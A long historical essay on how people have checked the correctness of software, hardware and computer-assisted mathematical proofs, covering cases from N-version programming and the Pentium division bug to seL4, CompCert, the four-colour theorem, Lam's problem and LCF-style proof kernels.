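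Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no company can confirm this by running a system and waiting. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments also could not justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at this level of reliability. The other obstacle to N-version programming was its cost, which language models have greatly reduced. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in the method, although AI models can share errors, as programmers do.

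### Seismic packages that disagreed

Scientists rarely commission several programs for one job, but they often have several because rival companies or laboratories each write their own. Oil companies, for example, map underground rock by sending sound waves into the ground and processing the echoes. By the early 1990s, about 15 large commercial packages could process the echoes, and most of their methods came from the same published descriptions.

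Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, ran nine of the packages, all written in Fortran, on the same data with the same settings. The companies behind them had quality-assurance staff and large sets of test data, so their standards were probably better than average for scientific software. But the results drifted apart as the processing went on, by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. The differences were too large for rounding to explain, and they were not random, so averaging the nine results would not have removed them. Geologists use the resulting maps to decide where to drill, and a consistent shift could lead them to the wrong place.

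Hatton and Roberts reported obvious faults to the developers to see whether corrections would bring the results closer together. But they had no reference program like Knight and Leveson's 28th to check the results against. When nine packages give nine different answers, at least eight are wrong, but comparing them does not show which ones, or whether any is right. Some of the differences may also have arisen because each company had to fill in details that the published descriptions left unspecified.

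In a separate study, Hatton ran automatic checkers over scientific and engineering programs from many fields. The checkers examined the code without running it, looking for misuses of the programming language that could cause a failure. They found about 12 serious faults per thousand lines of Fortran and 8 per thousand lines of C. Most would rarely affect a result, but users had no way of knowing when one did.

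### Density functional theory codes that came to agree

Physicists had more success with *density functional theory*, a method of calculating a material's properties from how its electrons are distributed. Many groups have written programs for it, using different approximations. *All-electron* programs model every electron. Faster programs replace the nucleus and inner electrons with a simplified substitute called a *pseudopotential*, and model only the outer electrons.

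Lejaeghere and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 15 codes, with 40 different pseudopotentials or other numerical choices. For crystals of 71 elements, each calculated how the energy changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched. Recent methods agreed with each other about as closely as high-precision experiments do, while older methods agreed less well. Developers had improved their pseudopotentials over the years, partly by testing them against all-electron results.

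The comparison covered only pure elements, and a pseudopotential that works for a pure metal may fail for its oxide. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations via reproducible and universal workflows* (Bosoni et al., 2024) therefore covered ten crystals, six of them oxides, for each of the first 96 elements. Bosoni and colleagues first checked two all-electron codes against each other on all 960 crystals, then used the agreed values to find and correct weaknesses in nine methods based on pseudopotentials.

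Agreement between two calculations proves little if they were adjusted to match, as Prony's computers apparently did when they reworked their figures until the two manuscripts agreed. A physicist who traces a disagreement to its cause, such as a pseudopotential that leaves out an electron that matters, has corrected a real error, but one who only adjusts a setting until the curves coincide may have hidden it. Agreement between the two all-electron codes is better evidence because neither was fitted to the other, though both could still contain the same mistake.

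All the codes also used the same approximate formula for how electrons affect each other. For silicon, this formula gives a spacing of about 5.47 ångströms between repeats of the crystal pattern, but the measured value is about 5.43, so even codes that agree closely will give a number that is slightly too large. The comparisons verify that the programs solve the chosen equations consistently, but only experiments can validate the equations themselves.

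### Manufactured solutions

A programmer with no second program for comparison can sometimes create a test problem with a known answer, as ENIAC's staff did for its multiplier. But most equations in physics have known solutions only in very simple cases. The *method of manufactured solutions* avoids this difficulty by starting from the answer. Patrick Roache, an American specialist in fluid dynamics, developed it with Stanly Steinberg in the 1980s and set it out in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2002).

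Suppose a program is meant to solve u″ = s(x), where s describes a source of heat, u is the temperature along a rod, and u″ is the rate at which the slope of u changes. The tester picks any convenient answer, say u = x⁴. Differentiating twice gives 12x², so the tester enters 12x² as the source and 0 and 1 as the temperatures at the two ends of the rod. The program should return x⁴. The example doesn't have to describe a real rod, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

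The program will not return x⁴ exactly, because it divides the rod into steps of length h and approximates u″ from neighbouring points:

u″(x) ≈ [u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h)] / h².

In theory, halving the step in this approximation should divide the error by four. The right answer at the middle of the rod is 0.0625. With steps of 0.1, a correct program gives 0.065, which is 0.0025 too high. With steps of 0.05, it gives 0.063125, which is 0.000625 too high, exactly a quarter of the previous error.

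Suppose the programmer mistyped a constant, so that the program multiplies u″ by 1.01. With steps of 0.1, the answer is about 0.0693, which might look like an ordinary approximation error. But as the steps get smaller, the answer settles near 0.0668, and the error never falls below about 0.0043. Checking how fast the error shrinks is therefore a much stricter test than checking whether one answer looks close enough.

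Kambiz Salari and Patrick Knupp tried the method at Sandia National Laboratories in 2000. One of them planted mistakes in working programs, and the other looked for them without knowing what they were. The method revealed the mistakes that stopped a program from approaching the right answer at the expected rate but, as expected, missed those that only made a program slower.

The test covers only the parts of a program that the chosen answer uses. For example, x⁴ does not change with time, so it cannot reveal a mistake in how the program steps forward in time. Testers therefore choose more complicated answers that involve every term in the equations, and use algebra software to work out the source. The test protects against the correlated errors of N-version programming, because a programmer's misunderstanding of the equations does not affect the known answer. But the tester and the programmer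 must both start from the right equations.

### Can anyone verify a model of the Earth?

Choosing the right equations and data is especially hard in the earth sciences. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Government agencies and their contractors had been describing models as verified or validated, including models used to judge whether buried nuclear waste would be safe.

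Oreskes and colleagues used "verify" in its ordinary sense of showing that something is true. That is possible in a closed system such as arithmetic, where conclusions follow from fixed premises. Natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, requires values for how easily water flows through the rock everywhere, but geologists can measure this at only a few boreholes and must estimate the rest. Even the measurements depend on further assumptions. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory, the data or any of those assumptions.

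Successful predictions do not prove that a model is true either, because a false model can make the same predictions. Inferring truth from them is a logical fallacy called *affirming the consequent*. For example, two models of the same steady groundwater flow might differ in that the second has twice as much rain soaking into the ground, and rock that lets water through twice as easily. Both predict the same water levels in every well, so measuring the levels cannot distinguish them. But water moves twice as fast in the second model, so a pollutant would reach a river in half the time. Someone who had checked the model only against water levels could be badly wrong about when the pollution would arrive.

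Oreskes and colleagues accepted that good predictions can partly confirm a model, and that more varied observations confirm it further. But they thought models were mainly useful for exploring questions, such as which measurements matter most, and that calling them validated would mislead the public.

Roache and other modellers replied that this argument relied on definitions engineers do not use. Verification in the engineering sense is possible, as manufactured solutions show. A 1998 guide from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics defined validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses, which does not require proving the model true. A wind-tunnel experiment can validate a model of lift on a wing to within a few per cent, even if the model is useless for predicting noise.

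This answers the claim that validation is impossible, but not the worry about how people use the word "validation". An engineer who validates a model for one purpose has evidence about cases similar to those tested, and must argue separately that a new case is similar enough. Weather forecasters can do this well because they compare their predictions with the weather every day. The US government's original safety standard for burying nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada covered 10,000 years, which is too long for anyone to wait to check the model against the result.

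## Proving that programs are correct, 1949 to 2017

Tests and comparisons cover only the inputs that somebody tries, and even a small program can have more possible inputs than anyone could run. A mathematical proof can cover all of them. Alan Turing showed how to construct such a proof in *Checking a large routine*, a talk he gave at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge on 24 June 1949.

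Turing compared checking a program to checking a sum, such as 1374 + 5906 + 6719 + 4337 + 7768. Because of the carries, a checker who sees only the answer, 26104, has to redo the whole addition. If the answer comes with the four column totals (34, 17, 29 and 23), the checker can confirm each column separately, in any order, and then combine them. Turing wanted programmers to similarly write down what should be true of the machine's memory at certain points in the program. The checker would then only have to confirm that each statement leads to the next.

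His example calculated factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, using only addition. He also asked the programmer to name a quantity that gets smaller at every step and cannot keep shrinking forever, which proves that the program will stop.

Turing's talk seems to have had little effect. *A large routine* (Wiedijk, 2016) reports that the physicist Douglas Hartree objected to Turing calling his argument inductive. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) credits John von Neumann with a similar early proof. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) describes how Robert Floyd rediscovered the method in 1967. Floyd attached the statements to the arrows of a flowchart, and hoped that computers would eventually do much of the checking. Two years later Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, replaced the flowchart with rules for ordinary program text.

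### A proof for a three-line loop

Floyd and Hoare both illustrated the method with division by repeated subtraction. Suppose x is a whole number, zero or more, and y is a whole number greater than zero. The program sets q to 0 and r to x, then runs this loop:

```
while r ≥ y:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

To divide 17 by 5, the program subtracts 5 three times. Each subtraction lowers r, from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, while q rises to 3, so the answer is 3 with a remainder of 2.

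That test covers one pair of numbers. To cover every pair, the programmer looks for an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and is still true after each pass through it. Here the invariant is

x = q × y + r, and r is not negative.

The equation q × y + r = x is true at the start, because q is 0 and r is x. Suppose it is true before some pass through the loop. The pass happens only if r is at least y, so r − y is not negative. After the pass, q × y + r becomes (q + 1) × y + (r − y). The added y and the subtracted y cancel, so the total is still x.

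The loop stops only when r is less than y. At that point x = q × y + r and r is between 0 and y − 1, so by definition q is the quotient and r is the remainder. The loop must stop, because r falls by at least 1 on every pass and cannot go below 0.

In modern notation, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before program C runs, then Q will be true if C finishes. Hoare's rule for loops is:

if {P and b} C {P}, then {P} while b do C {P and not b}.

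In the example, P is the invariant and b is the condition r ≥ y. The rule does not guarantee that the loop will stop. If y were 0, the invariant would stay true while the program subtracted 0 from r forever, so the programmer has to prove separately that the loop ends.

The proof also assumes that the machine's numbers behave like ordinary ones. Turing mentioned that his factorial had to be less than 2⁴⁰ to fit in the machine's memory but then ignored this limit, although 15! is already too large. Hoare chose axioms that also hold for the limited whole numbers in a computer. Others overlooked the problem. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, a Google engineer who had written Java's standard program for searching a sorted list, reported that it had contained a bug for about nine years. A version that Jon Bentley had proved correct in a textbook had the same bug. Both programs found the middle of the list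 by adding two positions and halving the sum, but in a list of more than about a billion entries the sum could exceed the largest number the machine could hold.

### Proofs that nobody would read

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that proofs would never play the same role for programs as they do in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, as its author explains it to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

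De Millo and colleagues thought that a long proof about a program would get none of this attention, because it would be too dull to read. Anyone who believed it would be doing so blindly. They did not object to short proofs about algorithms, which people do read and discuss. But they cited an estimate that more than half the code in working systems consisted of user interfaces and error messages, and noted that the French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates. The specification for such a system could be as long as the program and might change every day.

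De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that programmers revise a program and its specification to fit each other, so agreement between the two becomes weaker evidence, as it did with Prony's manuscripts. Because changing a single line can break a program, a proof about one version might be useless for the next. They predicted that nobody would ever verify a system large enough to do a real job.

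MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes the angry response to the paper by De Millo and colleagues. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called it a "political pamphlet from the middle ages", though he too distrusted long formal proofs and thought that nobody could delegate understanding to a machine. Leslie Lamport, looking back on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), credits De Millo and colleagues with some excellent observations but complains that they offered a choice between ignoring verification and accepting the unrealistic version that its most naive supporters wanted.

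The weak point in their argument is that people don't have to read a formal proof to check it. A fairly small program can do so by applying fixed rules to every line. People still have to read the specification, however, and their objection still largely applies there. DeMillo and Lipton restated their case in 2026, when AI systems were already writing long formal proofs.

### Fetzer's objection

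Hoare's 1969 paper began by calling programming an exact science, in which people could in principle work out every consequence of running a program from its text. The philosopher James Fetzer denied this in *Program Verification* (1988, reprinted in 2001). He argued that a proof can establish something about an algorithm because an algorithm is an abstract object, like a triangle. But a running program is a physical process, and people learn about physical processes by observing them, so he concluded that no proof about a program's text can guarantee what a machine will do.

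Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, protested that the journal should not have published Fetzer's article. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. If every possible program would meet the specification, proving that a particular one does takes one step. This refutes the claim, but a specification that rules nothing out is useless. Fetzer insisted in an online argument that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

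The two sides therefore disagreed less than the tone of their argument suggests. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also relies on assumptions about the steel, and the calculation is still worth doing. The practical question is how often real machines fail to behave as a proof assumes, and in 1988 there was little evidence about that.

### The VIPER microprocessor

Some evidence soon came from Britain's Ministry of Defence. Three of its researchers, led by John Cullyer, had designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems where a failure could kill people. They described the chip at four levels of detail, from a specification of what each instruction should do down to individual logic gates, and planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above it.

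Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, worked on the formal proofs using a proof assistant called HOL. According to MacKenzie, Cullyer had needed three weeks to outline on paper the first proof, which linked the top two levels. The HOL version took six person-months to set up and had more than a million steps. Cohn then tried to connect the specification to the third level, a diagram of the chip's main components. By May 1988 she had completed more than seven million steps, but decided that finishing would take too much more work.

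Companies were already selling the VIPER chip. Charter Technologies, a small firm that had licensed the technology, advertised a proof that the chip conformed to its specification. According to Hansard (1988), a defence minister told Parliament he expected to see VIPER in critical equipment from the early 1990s.

In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn objected to these advertisements for reasons close to Fetzer's. A chip is a physical object, and its designers' intentions are in their heads, so a proof can only connect written descriptions of the two. Cohn had found minor errors in both of the top two levels of description. The chips did not seem to have these errors, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. When she translated the component diagram into logic, she also swapped the names of two lines and derived plausible results from the faulty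 version before she noticed.

Her completed proof also covered less than a buyer might have assumed. Both top levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof would have held whatever that unit did. The specification left out what should happen when an operator resets the chip.

NASA commissioned a review from Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, of the Texas firm Computational Logic. In their *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* (1990), they accepted only Cohn's first proof as formal. VIPER's designers had checked the gates by simulating many cases, but had not proved that these covered every possible case. Brock and Hunt concluded that the chip had been "intensively simulated and informally checked" but not formally verified. Cullyer received a draft and wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margin.

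VIPER sold badly, partly because it was slow and customers preferred processors they knew. Its first commercial user, an Australian company developing a railway crossing system, threatened legal action, according to a press report circulated by Windley (1990). Charter sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before a judge could rule on what counts as a proof.

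Martyn Thomas, the head of a software company, defended the ministry's use of the word. He said that if only fully formal arguments count as proofs, then most of mathematics is unproved. He was right about mathematics, but even an ordinary mathematical proof is supposed to cover every case, and Brock and Hunt could not find an argument that VIPER's simulations did. In April 1991 the ministry issued a standard for safety-critical software in which it distinguished "formal proof" from "rigorous argument" and preferred formal proof. The dispute was only about what buyers of the VIPER chips had good reason to believe. MacKenzie points out that nobody had found a bug in the chips.

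### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium processor did have a bug. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. He used several personal computers and compared their results. In March 1994 he started using a Pentium as well, and in June he noticed that his totals disagreed.

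Nicely spent about four months ruling out his own program, the compiler and other parts of the computer. He traced the error to the primes 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. The Pentium calculated the reciprocal of the first prime correctly to only eight significant digits. Multiplying that prime by its reciprocal should give 1, but the Pentium gave about 0.9999999963. Older processors, with a different design, gave the right answer.

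The Pentium's division fault was in a lookup table. The chip worked out the answer two binary digits at a time, using the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far to look up the next two. Five of the table's 1,066 entries contained 0 instead of 2. If the chip used one of them, later steps could not correct the error. Intel blamed a script that had left out the entries while copying the table into the chip's design.

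The worst errors were easy to see. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Intel estimated that the chip would get about one in nine billion random divisions wrong, and that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated that some users would meet one every 24 days, and stopped shipping its Pentium computers. In December Intel agreed to replace any faulty chip on request, and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

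Intel and its rival AMD then made more use of formal proof. In 1995 J Strother Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used the theorem prover ACL2 to verify the division program in AMD's K5 processor. David Russinoff later applied ACL2 to the arithmetic circuits of the AMD Athlon. Engineers had already run 80 million tests on the design, but the attempt to prove it correct exposed further bugs, which AMD fixed before making the chip.

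In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009), Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel described using proof as the main method of checking the part of the chip that carries out instructions. They dropped the usual programme of simulated tests for that part. The work took about 20 person-years. Arithmetic circuits suit this approach unusually well, because the IEEE standard gives one right answer for every division. Few programs have such a short and stable specification, and few companies have as strong a financial motive as Intel, which had faced a bill of $475 million for five wrong entries in a table.

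### Hoare's question in 1996

Most software developers carried on without proofs, and their programs worked better than Hoare had expected. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he recalled predictions that unreliability would severely limit the size of software systems. He cited an analysis by MacKenzie that attributed only about ten deaths to software errors, most of them from wrong radiation doses for cancer patients.

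Hoare answered that programmers had used the same methods as other engineers. They reviewed designs carefully before writing much code, aimed their tests at likely mistakes, and corrected errors that customers found. They also over-engineered their programs, for example by including extra code to detect and repair damaged data. Proof had played only a small direct part, but Hoare thought that research on it had improved programming languages and given programmers better ways to think about their work.

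This answer fits ordinary software, whose users can report a crash and install a fix. It is less reassuring for systems that must not fail even once, or whose errors might go unnoticed, as the error in Nicely's sums could have. A low number of deaths also depends on what people have trusted software to do.

### A verified kernel

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved the correctness of a working operating-system kernel, the central program that controls memory and decides what other programs may do. De Millo and colleagues had thought this impossible. The kernel, seL4, had about 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein's team described using Isabelle to prove that the code could behave only in ways that the specification allowed.

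The proof took about 20 person-years and was roughly 200,000 lines long. About 11 person-years went into seL4 itself, and the rest into tools and methods that others could reuse. Earlier testing and use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found another 144. Isabelle checked the proof, so people could benefit from it without reading every line.

The experience also supported some of the 1979 objections. The specification was 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code, but reworking the proof took about 17% of the original effort. AI systems that write proofs of software may reduce the work of updating proofs.

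Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware worked, and that about 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed most of the reliance on the compiler by proving that the compiled kernel matched its C code. They still had to assume that the hardware worked, which is consistent with Fetzer's argument.

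### Random tests of a verified compiler

Compilers provided a better test of how much it helps to prove a program correct, because researchers could compare verified and ordinary compilers on the same inputs. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their program, Csmith, generated random C programs whose meaning the language standard fully defined. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether their outputs differed.

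Three years of testing with Csmith uncovered more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some inputs and silently produced wrong code on others. The testers never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong result, which is more encouraging than Knight and Leveson's experiment. But Csmith would not have detected a mistake that every compiler made.

One of the compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had developed and largely proved correct with the proof assistant now called Rocq. They proved that any compiled program CompCert produces behaves as its source code allows. Csmith still found wrong-code errors in early versions, but these came from parts that the proof did not cover.

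In one error, CompCert produced an instruction for the PowerPC processor containing the number −44,432, although the instruction had room only for numbers down to −32,768. Leroy's model of the processor left out this limit, on the assumption that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject any number that was out of range. The assembler did reject it, so the error did not go unnoticed.

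Yang and colleagues found no errors in the verified middle part of CompCert, although they found errors in the same part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler in which they could not find a wrong-code bug, after about six years of processor time spent testing it. This is good evidence that the proof helped prevent bugs, because the same tests had found them in all the other compilers. However, CompCert also performed fewer optimisations than its rivals, so it had fewer places to go wrong.

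### Bugs where the proofs stopped

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified *distributed systems*, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Such systems are hard to test because messages can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order, and any machine can fail at any moment.

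Reading and testing the code of the verified systems revealed 16 bugs. None was in the communication protocols that the developers had proved correct, whereas reports on similar unverified systems did include protocol bugs. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. In one system, this code could only handle a user's request that arrived in one piece, so the server failed to read requests that the network had split.

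Three more bugs were in specifications. One specification was supposed to require a system to carry out each request exactly once, but a program could violate this and still pass. The last two bugs were in the tools that ran the proof checks, which could sometimes report success for a program that had not passed.

De Millo and colleagues had feared that the word "verified" would make programmers careless about everything the proof left out. Some of these bugs were simple enough to suggest that this had happened, or at least that nobody had tested the connecting code very hard. In response, Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundaries between verified and unverified parts, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

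## Mathematical proofs by computer, 1976 to 2020

While computer scientists were trying to prove programs correct, a few mathematicians relied on programs without such proofs to prove theorems. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, used about 1,200 hours of computer time to prove the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They acknowledged that the computations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally found acceptable.

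### What Appel and Haken left to the machine

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. A group of neighbouring countries, or *configuration*, is *reducible* if that map cannot contain it, because a four-colouring of a smaller map could be adapted to the whole map. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every map that needs five colours contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of only reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

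Appel and Haken found their unavoidable set by a counting argument. In the smallest counterexample, three countries meet at every corner. They gave each country a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours, counting the sea as a country. The charges always add up to 12. The faces of a cube, for example, form a map of six countries with four neighbours each, so each country has a charge of 2 and the total is 12. Appel and Haken then wrote more than 300 rules for moving charge from one country to another. Moving charge doesn't change the total, so some country still has a positive charge afterwards. They showed that the map around any such country contains one of their 1,834 configurations.

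They did most of this part by hand and left the reducibility tests to the computer. A configuration could have a ring of up to 14 countries around it, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 colourings, ignoring which colour is which. In the basic test, the program first found the colourings of the ring that could extend to the countries inside. It then looked for colourings that would turn into one of these after swapping two colours in part of the map, and repeated this until it found no more. If these steps accounted for every colouring of the ring, the configuration was reducible.

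The best-known error in Appel and Haken's proof was in the part for human readers, although critics worried about the program. This part filled hundreds of pages with diagrams, which Haken's daughter Dorothea helped check. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked about 40% of it for his master's thesis and found a mistake, which Appel and Haken repaired. They published further corrections in 1989.

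Robertson, Sanders and colleagues knew of no one who had independently checked all of the part done by hand, and found this more disturbing than the use of a computer. In 1997 they published a simpler proof with 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge. A computer could check both parts, and Gašper Fijavž wrote a second set of programs to do so.

Most mathematicians had to rely on other people's word, including Richard Lipton, one of the 1979 critics of program proofs. In *the four color theorem*, Lipton (2009) wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he admired Haken for giving most of the credit to earlier mathematicians. "Someone like that deserves to be right", he added. Such personal impressions are very weak evidence that the proof's 1,834 configurations were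 checked correctly.

### Whether the proof made mathematics empirical

Thomas Tymoczko argued that the theorem rested on an empirical premise about computers. He started from the view that a proof should be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that each step is right. To show what he thought had changed, he imagined a community on Mars with a brilliant mathematician called Simon. Simon's proofs are so good that, when he later announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone to follow, the others accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" was a similar appeal to authority, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

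The philosopher Paul Teller answered that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken had only found a new way to check. Other critics argued that traditional mathematics already relied on the same kind of evidence. Someone who accepts a ten-page calculation also relies on a belief about the world, namely that whoever did it made no mistake.

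These replies seem right about the principle, but they don't settle how far to trust a particular program. A person following an argument may notice that a step makes no sense, whereas a program that skips a case by mistake keeps running. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, wrote that many mathematicians still distrusted computers almost half a century later.

### Lam's search for a projective plane

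Clement Lam, a mathematician at Concordia University, tried to estimate the chance that his own computer proof was wrong. The proof concerned *projective planes*, which are sets of points and lines where any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. A plane *of order 10* would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line. Mathematicians had found planes of every order below 10 except 6, which a theorem rules out, but no theorem settled whether one of order 10 exists.

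A table of 111 rows and 111 columns can represent such a plane, with a 1 wherever a line passes through a point and a 0 elsewhere. Adding any selection of rows column by column, and writing 1 for each odd total and 0 for each even one, gives a new row. Earlier work on error-correcting codes, combined with computer searches that ruled out rows with 12, 15 or 16 ones, showed that if the plane existed, 24,675 of these new rows would have to contain exactly 19 ones. Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz therefore only had to show that no row with 19 ones could exist.

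Lam's team searched for a projective plane of order 10 by listing more than half a million ways to fill in the start of the table that would describe one, then trying to extend each. The search took about two years on a VAX computer and three months on a Cray-1A supercomputer. In November 1988, a week after the run had apparently finished, Lam learned that the program had reported "error number 4" on one case. His team had last looked at the program two years earlier and had to find an old listing to work out what the error meant. They resolved the problem and in 1989 published their result that no plane of order 10 exists.

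A search that finds nothing is especially hard to trust, because a program that mistakenly skips cases can also find nothing. Lam wrote in *Is This Really the End?* that the Cray was said to change bits of its memory at random about once every thousand hours, so he expected two or three such errors during the run. The team found one by accident when they repeated the last 1,000 cases after a hardware problem and got different statistics for one of them. Lam asked how anyone should receive a proof that was "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors".

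He answered that random errors would have to hit exactly the wrong case. If a plane existed, each of its 24,675 rows with 19 ones would give the program a place to start. In the worst case, these would all be copies of a single starting pattern, so one error there could hide the plane. But there were half a million patterns, so three random errors would have only about a six in a million chance of hitting that one. The plane would probably have several different starting patterns, and random errors would be even less likely to hide them all.

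The estimate covers hardware faults, and Lam knew that programming mistakes were a separate problem. A mistake in the program could remove every copy of a pattern in the same way, so the risk of such a mistake can't be divided by half a million. Lam and his colleagues had compared two programs on selected cases, but he still called the result experimental and said that it desperately needed independent verification.

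### The search repeated with certificates

In 2011 a Carleton University student, D. J. Roy, repeated the search with new programs and also found no plane. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, repeated it by translating the problem into logic and giving it to a *SAT solver*, a general-purpose program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. If none exists, the solver can output a certificate that a separate program can check.

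Bright and colleagues also found no plane, but their counts of starting patterns differed from Lam's in eight of the 45 main cases. In seven of these Lam had counted more patterns, which would do no harm if the extra ones were duplicates. In the eighth he had counted 5,958, and they found 8,040. If his program had missed more than 2,000 patterns, his search was incomplete. The problem was hard to see in the overall totals because the surpluses and the shortfall nearly cancelled. Lam had 639,624 patterns and Bright and colleagues had 639,075, a difference of less than 0.1%.

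Roy's total matched neither of these. Nobody could find out why, because Lam's and Roy's programs and data no longer existed. In the talk *Can We Trust the Machine?*, Bright (2026) gave a clearer example of a mistake. Roy's search had supposedly shown that it was impossible to complete even 51 columns of the table in a certain way, but the SAT solver did so. Roy's independent check had therefore reached the right conclusion despite an error somewhere in its search.

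The SAT solver's certificates for the hardest part of Lam's problem fill about 110 tebibytes (121 terabytes), and checking them took 33,000 hours of processor time, or almost four years on a single core. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) had covered an easier part with certificates of about one terabyte. A reader no longer has to trust the search, but must still trust some older theorems that nobody has yet checked by machine and the scripts that translated the problem into logic.

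### Kepler's conjecture and its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement packs equal balls more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) puts the proof at some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation.

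Hales first showed that any better packing would have to contain a small cluster of balls with special properties. A program then listed the more than 5,000 possible patterns of such clusters. For each pattern, other programs tried to show that its distances and angles would have to satisfy contradictory inequalities.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of referees. After years of work, they told the editor they were "99 percent" certain it was correct but could not vouch for the computer calculations, according to the journal *Science*. They had checked many individual claims in detail and found them essentially correct. Such spot checks are good at revealing a careless author, but they can easily miss one bad inequality among a thousand, which would be enough to invalidate the proof. The *Annals* published the proof in 2005 anyway, and a fuller version appeared elsewhere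 in 2006.

In January 2003, before the referees had finished, Hales announced a project called Flyspeck to produce a proof that a machine could check down to the basic rules of logic.

### Small checkers for long proofs

By then the idea of such a checker was more than thirty years old. In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, a language for writing proofs with every step spelled out. Checking one of these proofs requires only a few mechanical rules. A system meets what people now call *de Bruijn's criterion* if it produces proofs that a small, simple program can check. A sceptic can then read the program, or write another one. As with Freivalds's test, it doesn't matter who or what produced the work being checked.

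Automath was tedious to use. In 1977 Bert van Benthem Jutting finished translating into Automath a textbook by Edmund Landau, which builds up ordinary numbers from a few axioms, and the translation was many times longer than the original. Later *proof assistants*, in which people write proofs for a machine to check, automate more of the routine work. They are much larger programs as a result, so their designers needed a way to stop a mistake in the extra code from producing a false theorem.

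In the 1970s, Robin Milner wrote a proof checker called LCF at Stanford, but it kept every step of a proof and ran out of memory. At Edinburgh, he and his colleagues wrote a new version in ML, a programming language they invented for the purpose. Every value in ML has a type, such as "number" or "list". Milner added a type called "theorem" and let only one small part of the system, the *kernel*, create values of this type.

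The kernel contains the axioms and a function for each rule of logic. One function, for example, takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Given "A implies B" and "C", it reports an error. Users can write any program to search for a proof, but the program can only get a theorem by calling the kernel, because ML rejects any program that tries to make one another way. A mistake in the search program therefore cannot produce a false theorem, though it may waste a week of computing.

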